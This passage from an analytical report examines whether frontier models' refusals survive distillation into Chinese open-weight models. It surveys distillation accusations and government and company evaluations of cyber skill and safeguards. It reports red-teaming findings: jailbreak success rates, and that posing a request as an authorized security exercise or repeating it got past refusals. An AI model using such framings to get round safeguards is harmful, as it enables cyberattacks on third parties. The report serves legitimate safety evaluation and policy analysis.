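The human repairs would show how much of any change comes from the subject matter. The starting model's own repairs would show the effect of training on familiar text, which hardly weakened refusals in Konig's experiments. The last set would test whether a developer can keep both the new skill and the old refusals.

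Every copy, the untrained starting model and the teacher would take the same tests. New capture-the-flag exercises without published solutions would measure skill, and someone would check the records for cheating. A set of harmful cyber requests and a set of legitimate security requests would measure refusals. The researchers would run any attack code the models wrote in response to the harmful requests in an isolated environment to see whether it worked.

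If the tests were small, chance variation could easily obscure a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 30%, the researchers would need about 290 harmful requests per model, by the usual formula for comparing two independent groups. They would also need several training runs for each data set, since Dang's results varied widely from run to run.

If training on the teacher's repairs raised skill more than training on human repairs did, but weakened refusals equally, the extra skill would come from the teacher and the loss of refusals would come from ordinary fine-tuning damage. Repeating the experiment with a raw starting model would also test whether a student can learn the teacher's caution from the teacher's repairs.

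## Open-weight models said to be distilled from frontier systems

American AI companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission, and argue that the resulting models have the teachers' skills but not their safeguards. If the accusation of distillation is true, some of the strongest open-weight models are partly students of Claude or GPT, and tests of them show how much of a teacher's refusal behavior carries over when a large developer does the distilling. But the American companies have published far more about how their rivals collected data than about the models those rivals trained.

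### What the companies documented

The most detailed account is Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts aimed to collect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
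| Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Most of these details come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted at the time that the accusations had drawn a lot of criticism.

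In September Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In October Anthropic also accused Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models, but press accounts of the accusation differ. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Z.ai as having extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes it only as having attempted to distil Claude while developing that model.

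OpenAI has made similar accusations. It earlier alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models and found ways around access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI also found a campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the campaign reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. OpenAI traced a core group of users to people associated with Moonshot, but it couldn't tell whether a single actor was behind the whole campaign. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO.

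The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported and less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's use of Claude as quite small and the effect of the three campaigns as very mixed. It adds that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, and that the developers may have used American models more than anyone has tracked.

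### From collected data to missing safeguards

Claims about whether the resulting models keep safeguards vary in strength. Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then, more cautiously, that such models are "unlikely to retain" them. In November, OpenAI claimed only that a second model can learn advanced skills without inheriting the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes the most definite claim, that students learn little or no safety training, but elsewhere in the same brief warns only that people can copy a model's capabilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures.

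Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) warns instead that distillation lets developers copy capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". On this account, the problem is that developers don't build enough safeguards of their own, which could be true whether or not refusals pass from teacher to student.

None of these documents reports how often a model refused before and after training on the collected data. The February post contains no tests of the accused companies' models, and the published accounts of OpenAI's transfer study cover only skill.

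The data the developers collected lend the inference some support. Most of the prompts concerned coding, tool use and reasoning. By the coverage argument, answers to such prompts contain few refusals, so a student trained on them learns few. But the models were also trained on other data. A developer can add its own safety training, and the Chinese developers' training data are largely unknown.

Developers can also choose to copy a teacher's caution. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. DeepSeek could have collected refusals of cyberattack requests in the same way. Moonshot may have collected refusals unintentionally if it kept Claude's answers to the requests it relayed, since some customers will have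 asked for things that Claude declines to do.

### Denials and interests

According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusations in February, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment in October.

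The two sides may also mean different things by distillation. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. Moonshot could have used some of Claude's answers in its training data and still honestly deny that Kimi K3 is a distilled model.

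Both sides have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones. Anthropic also supports US export controls on advanced chips and cites the distillation campaigns as a reason for those controls. It claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on skills taken from American models and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. Anthropic was considering a stock market listing when it criticized GLM-5.3 in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Brockman had warned in August that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". However, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue by blocking distillers, so its short-term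 interests don't all favor making accusations.

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI. A company in that position has good reason not to admit copying a competitor. Z.ai also promotes GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to restricted American models. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

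CAISI is not neutral either. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its 2025 DeepSeek results as evidence that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But its measurements of cyber skill agree well with those of the UK AI Security Institute. Both found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, although it did worse on the UK institute's simulated networks.

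### Tests of the finished models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. This is CAISI's most widely quoted finding about refusals. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated. The best US model also solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

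TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran all the models' weights itself, without using the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are private. Filters outside the models may have blocked some requests to these two, while DeepSeek's models had only their trained refusals. The gap between the US and DeepSeek models is too large for filters to obviously explain all of it, but the comparison doesn't isolate trained behavior.

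Four newer open-weight models were tested in 2026. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and then GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, as described by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The table includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to trusted defenders.

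| Model | Tested by | Cyber skill | Cyber refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Solved an estimated 32% of hard capture-the-flag exercises (GPT-5.5: 71%) | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Solved 39% of the same exercises; scored 21% on ExploitBench (Mythos Preview: 57%) | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Scored 32% on ExploitBench (GLM-5.2 in the same test: 24%) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks |
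| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues | Built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview: 56 of 410) | Refused over 90% of harmful requests in its released form |

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Two other groups did examine this model's refusals. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused short cyber tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse engineering software. Repeating the request a few times overcame these refusals.

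FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested DeepSeek's newer model on harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons, including biological weapons. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct request, but attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time using known jailbreaks. The model seems about as vulnerable to jailbreaks as R1-0528 was.

#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

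GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how openly malicious the request was. It refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. Public jailbreaks did little to overcome these refusals and often made the model's answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 worked on all ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose, but the sample is small enough that the true refusal rate for such work could be as high as about a quarter.

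Kimi K3 was similarly willing to build exploits but not very good at it. It never gained full control in ExploitBench's 41 cases, while the leading US models did so 20 times. The testers also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The published assessment doesn't cover openly malicious requests, so Kimi K3 might refuse those as often as GLM-5.2 does.

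#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. They differed by six successes out of 410, which could easily be due to chance. In a harder internal test reported by Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was further behind Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and placed it about four months behind the best US models, Kumari reports.

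Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", yet Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified model refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. Both descriptions can be true because the refusals were easy to get around. GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorized security exercise. Fasano and colleagues give a range of 64% to 100% for getting past its safeguards, but the 100% figure comes from a modified copy rather than the model Z.ai released.

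The same attacks failed against what Fasano and colleagues call "safeguarded" Claude models. They probably tested Claude with its outside filters on, as ordinary customers use it. That is a sensible way to test which product is easier to misuse, but it can't show whether Claude's trained refusals are stronger than GLM-5.3's. A claim of authorization is also not always a trick, since professional security testers make it truthfully.

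### Whether distillation explains the results

Linking a model's permissiveness to distillation requires evidence that the model was distilled, and that evidence is incomplete for the models in these tests. In August 2026, researchers found similarities between Kimi K3's reasoning and Claude's, but they said the comparison cannot establish distillation.

The dates don't settle it either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the large spikes in the campaign that OpenAI detected came on July 24 and 25. The requests in those spikes can't have contributed to the released version, though earlier ones might have. Anthropic's February evidence predates the model, but it doesn't show which of Moonshot's models used the data. MiniMax is the best-documented case, with the most exchanges and a model in training at the time, but none of the evaluations above covers a MiniMax model.

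Distillation might also explain Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest exploits, as the headline of The Decoder's report suggests, since harmless coding data contain few examples of exploitation. But the same weakness could come from a developer having less computing power or less interest in security. And GLM-5.3, which Anthropic accuses Z.ai of also building with distilled skills, did produce complete exploits.

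#### Filters that never reach the student

Much of the difference between a closed American model and a downloaded Chinese one comes from filters. CAISI tested the safeguards of US models as the public gets them, with any filters on, but tested their skills with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. Having both sets of tests helps to separate the filters from the trained refusals.

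With only their trained refusals active, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. They could not have scored so well if they had declined most of the work, so their trained refusals did little to prevent exploit building when the request stated no malicious purpose. A student that copied this behavior perfectly would also build exploits on request, so the willingness of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to do so is poor evidence that a teacher's refusals were lost in distillation.

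Openly malicious requests are a better test, because closed models have been trained to decline them. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused most or all such requests when asked directly. If all three learned partly from American models, then distilled models can still refuse these requests. Their developers could have added the refusals afterwards, though, so this doesn't prove that the models inherited them.

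#### Safety training and deliberate choices

A developer that does little safety training will get a permissive model whether or not it uses distillation. R1's trained refusals were weak, but V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests suggests that DeepSeek has since done more safety training. V4 Pro is still weak against jailbreaks, as one would expect if that training covered plain requests but not disguised ones.

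Some permissiveness is intentional. Z.ai told Reuters that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks while allowing work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorized testing. GLM-5.2 behaves roughly as if it had been trained under such a policy, refusing requests that state a malicious purpose and helping with most others. OpenAI similarly chose to train GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more permissive.

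OpenAI, however, controls who can use its permissive model. Z.ai also tried to keep some control. It planned to reserve sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, according to eWeek. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. The company also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Reuters quotes critics who point out that such measures are harder to enforce once people can download the model.

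#### An open-weight model with strong refusals

OpenAI's gpt-oss is evidence that open-weight models don't necessarily have weak refusals. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included it with three other US models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic reports that the US models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100%. NIST's announcement has no separate figure for gpt-oss, but if it fell within the US range, an open-weight model resisted those jailbreaks about as well as closed ones.

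A developer can evidently train strong refusals into an open-weight model. But gpt-oss is a weak test of whether students inherit refusals through distillation. If OpenAI trained it on output from larger models, the company could have deliberately included prompts that those models refused, along with the refusals. Someone distilling secretly through fake accounts could do the same, but would have less reason to, because requests for malware waste paid queries and may attract attention.

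Differences between Chinese models also suggest that the developer matters. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including a DeepSeek V4 model and Kimi K2.6. In February, Anthropic accused the makers of those two models of distillation, but not Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2. That pattern fits the idea that distillation weakens refusals, but Anthropic has since accused Z.ai too, and three models from three developers can't separate the effect of distillation from everything else the developers did differently.

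Only Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax could compare their models with the starting models and with versions trained without the American data, and none has published such a comparison.

### Why inheritance still matters when refusals are removable

UK AISI and CAISI both note that anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can remove its refusals, often easily. Whether an open-weight student inherited its teacher's refusals therefore makes little difference to a determined and competent attacker, who will get a permissive model either way. The model's capabilities still limit the damage such an attacker can do.

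If distillation helps open-weight models catch up with closed models sooner, it makes attacks easier even when the student refuses as often as its teacher. UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that the estimate may not hold for models as strong as Mythos Preview, which improved on its predecessors by an unusually large amount. None of the evaluations shows how much of the narrowing is due to distillation.

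UK AISI put the cost of a long run against a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. V4 Pro got less far into the network than the others, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

Inherited refusals still matter for people who use a model without modifying it. Tom's Hardware points out that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Many users will therefore rely on a hosting company, and most of them will get the released version, perhaps with filters the host has added. A model that declines openly malicious requests will deter some casual misuse and may stop an agent from following a harmful instruction that its owner never intended.

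Refusals matter more in a distilled model whose developer keeps the weights private, because users can't alter the model to remove them. Such refusals give lasting protection to the extent that they withstand jailbreaks. The public evidence about suspected students of Claude and GPT comes mostly from open-weight models, which outsiders can test but in which inherited refusals offer the least protection.
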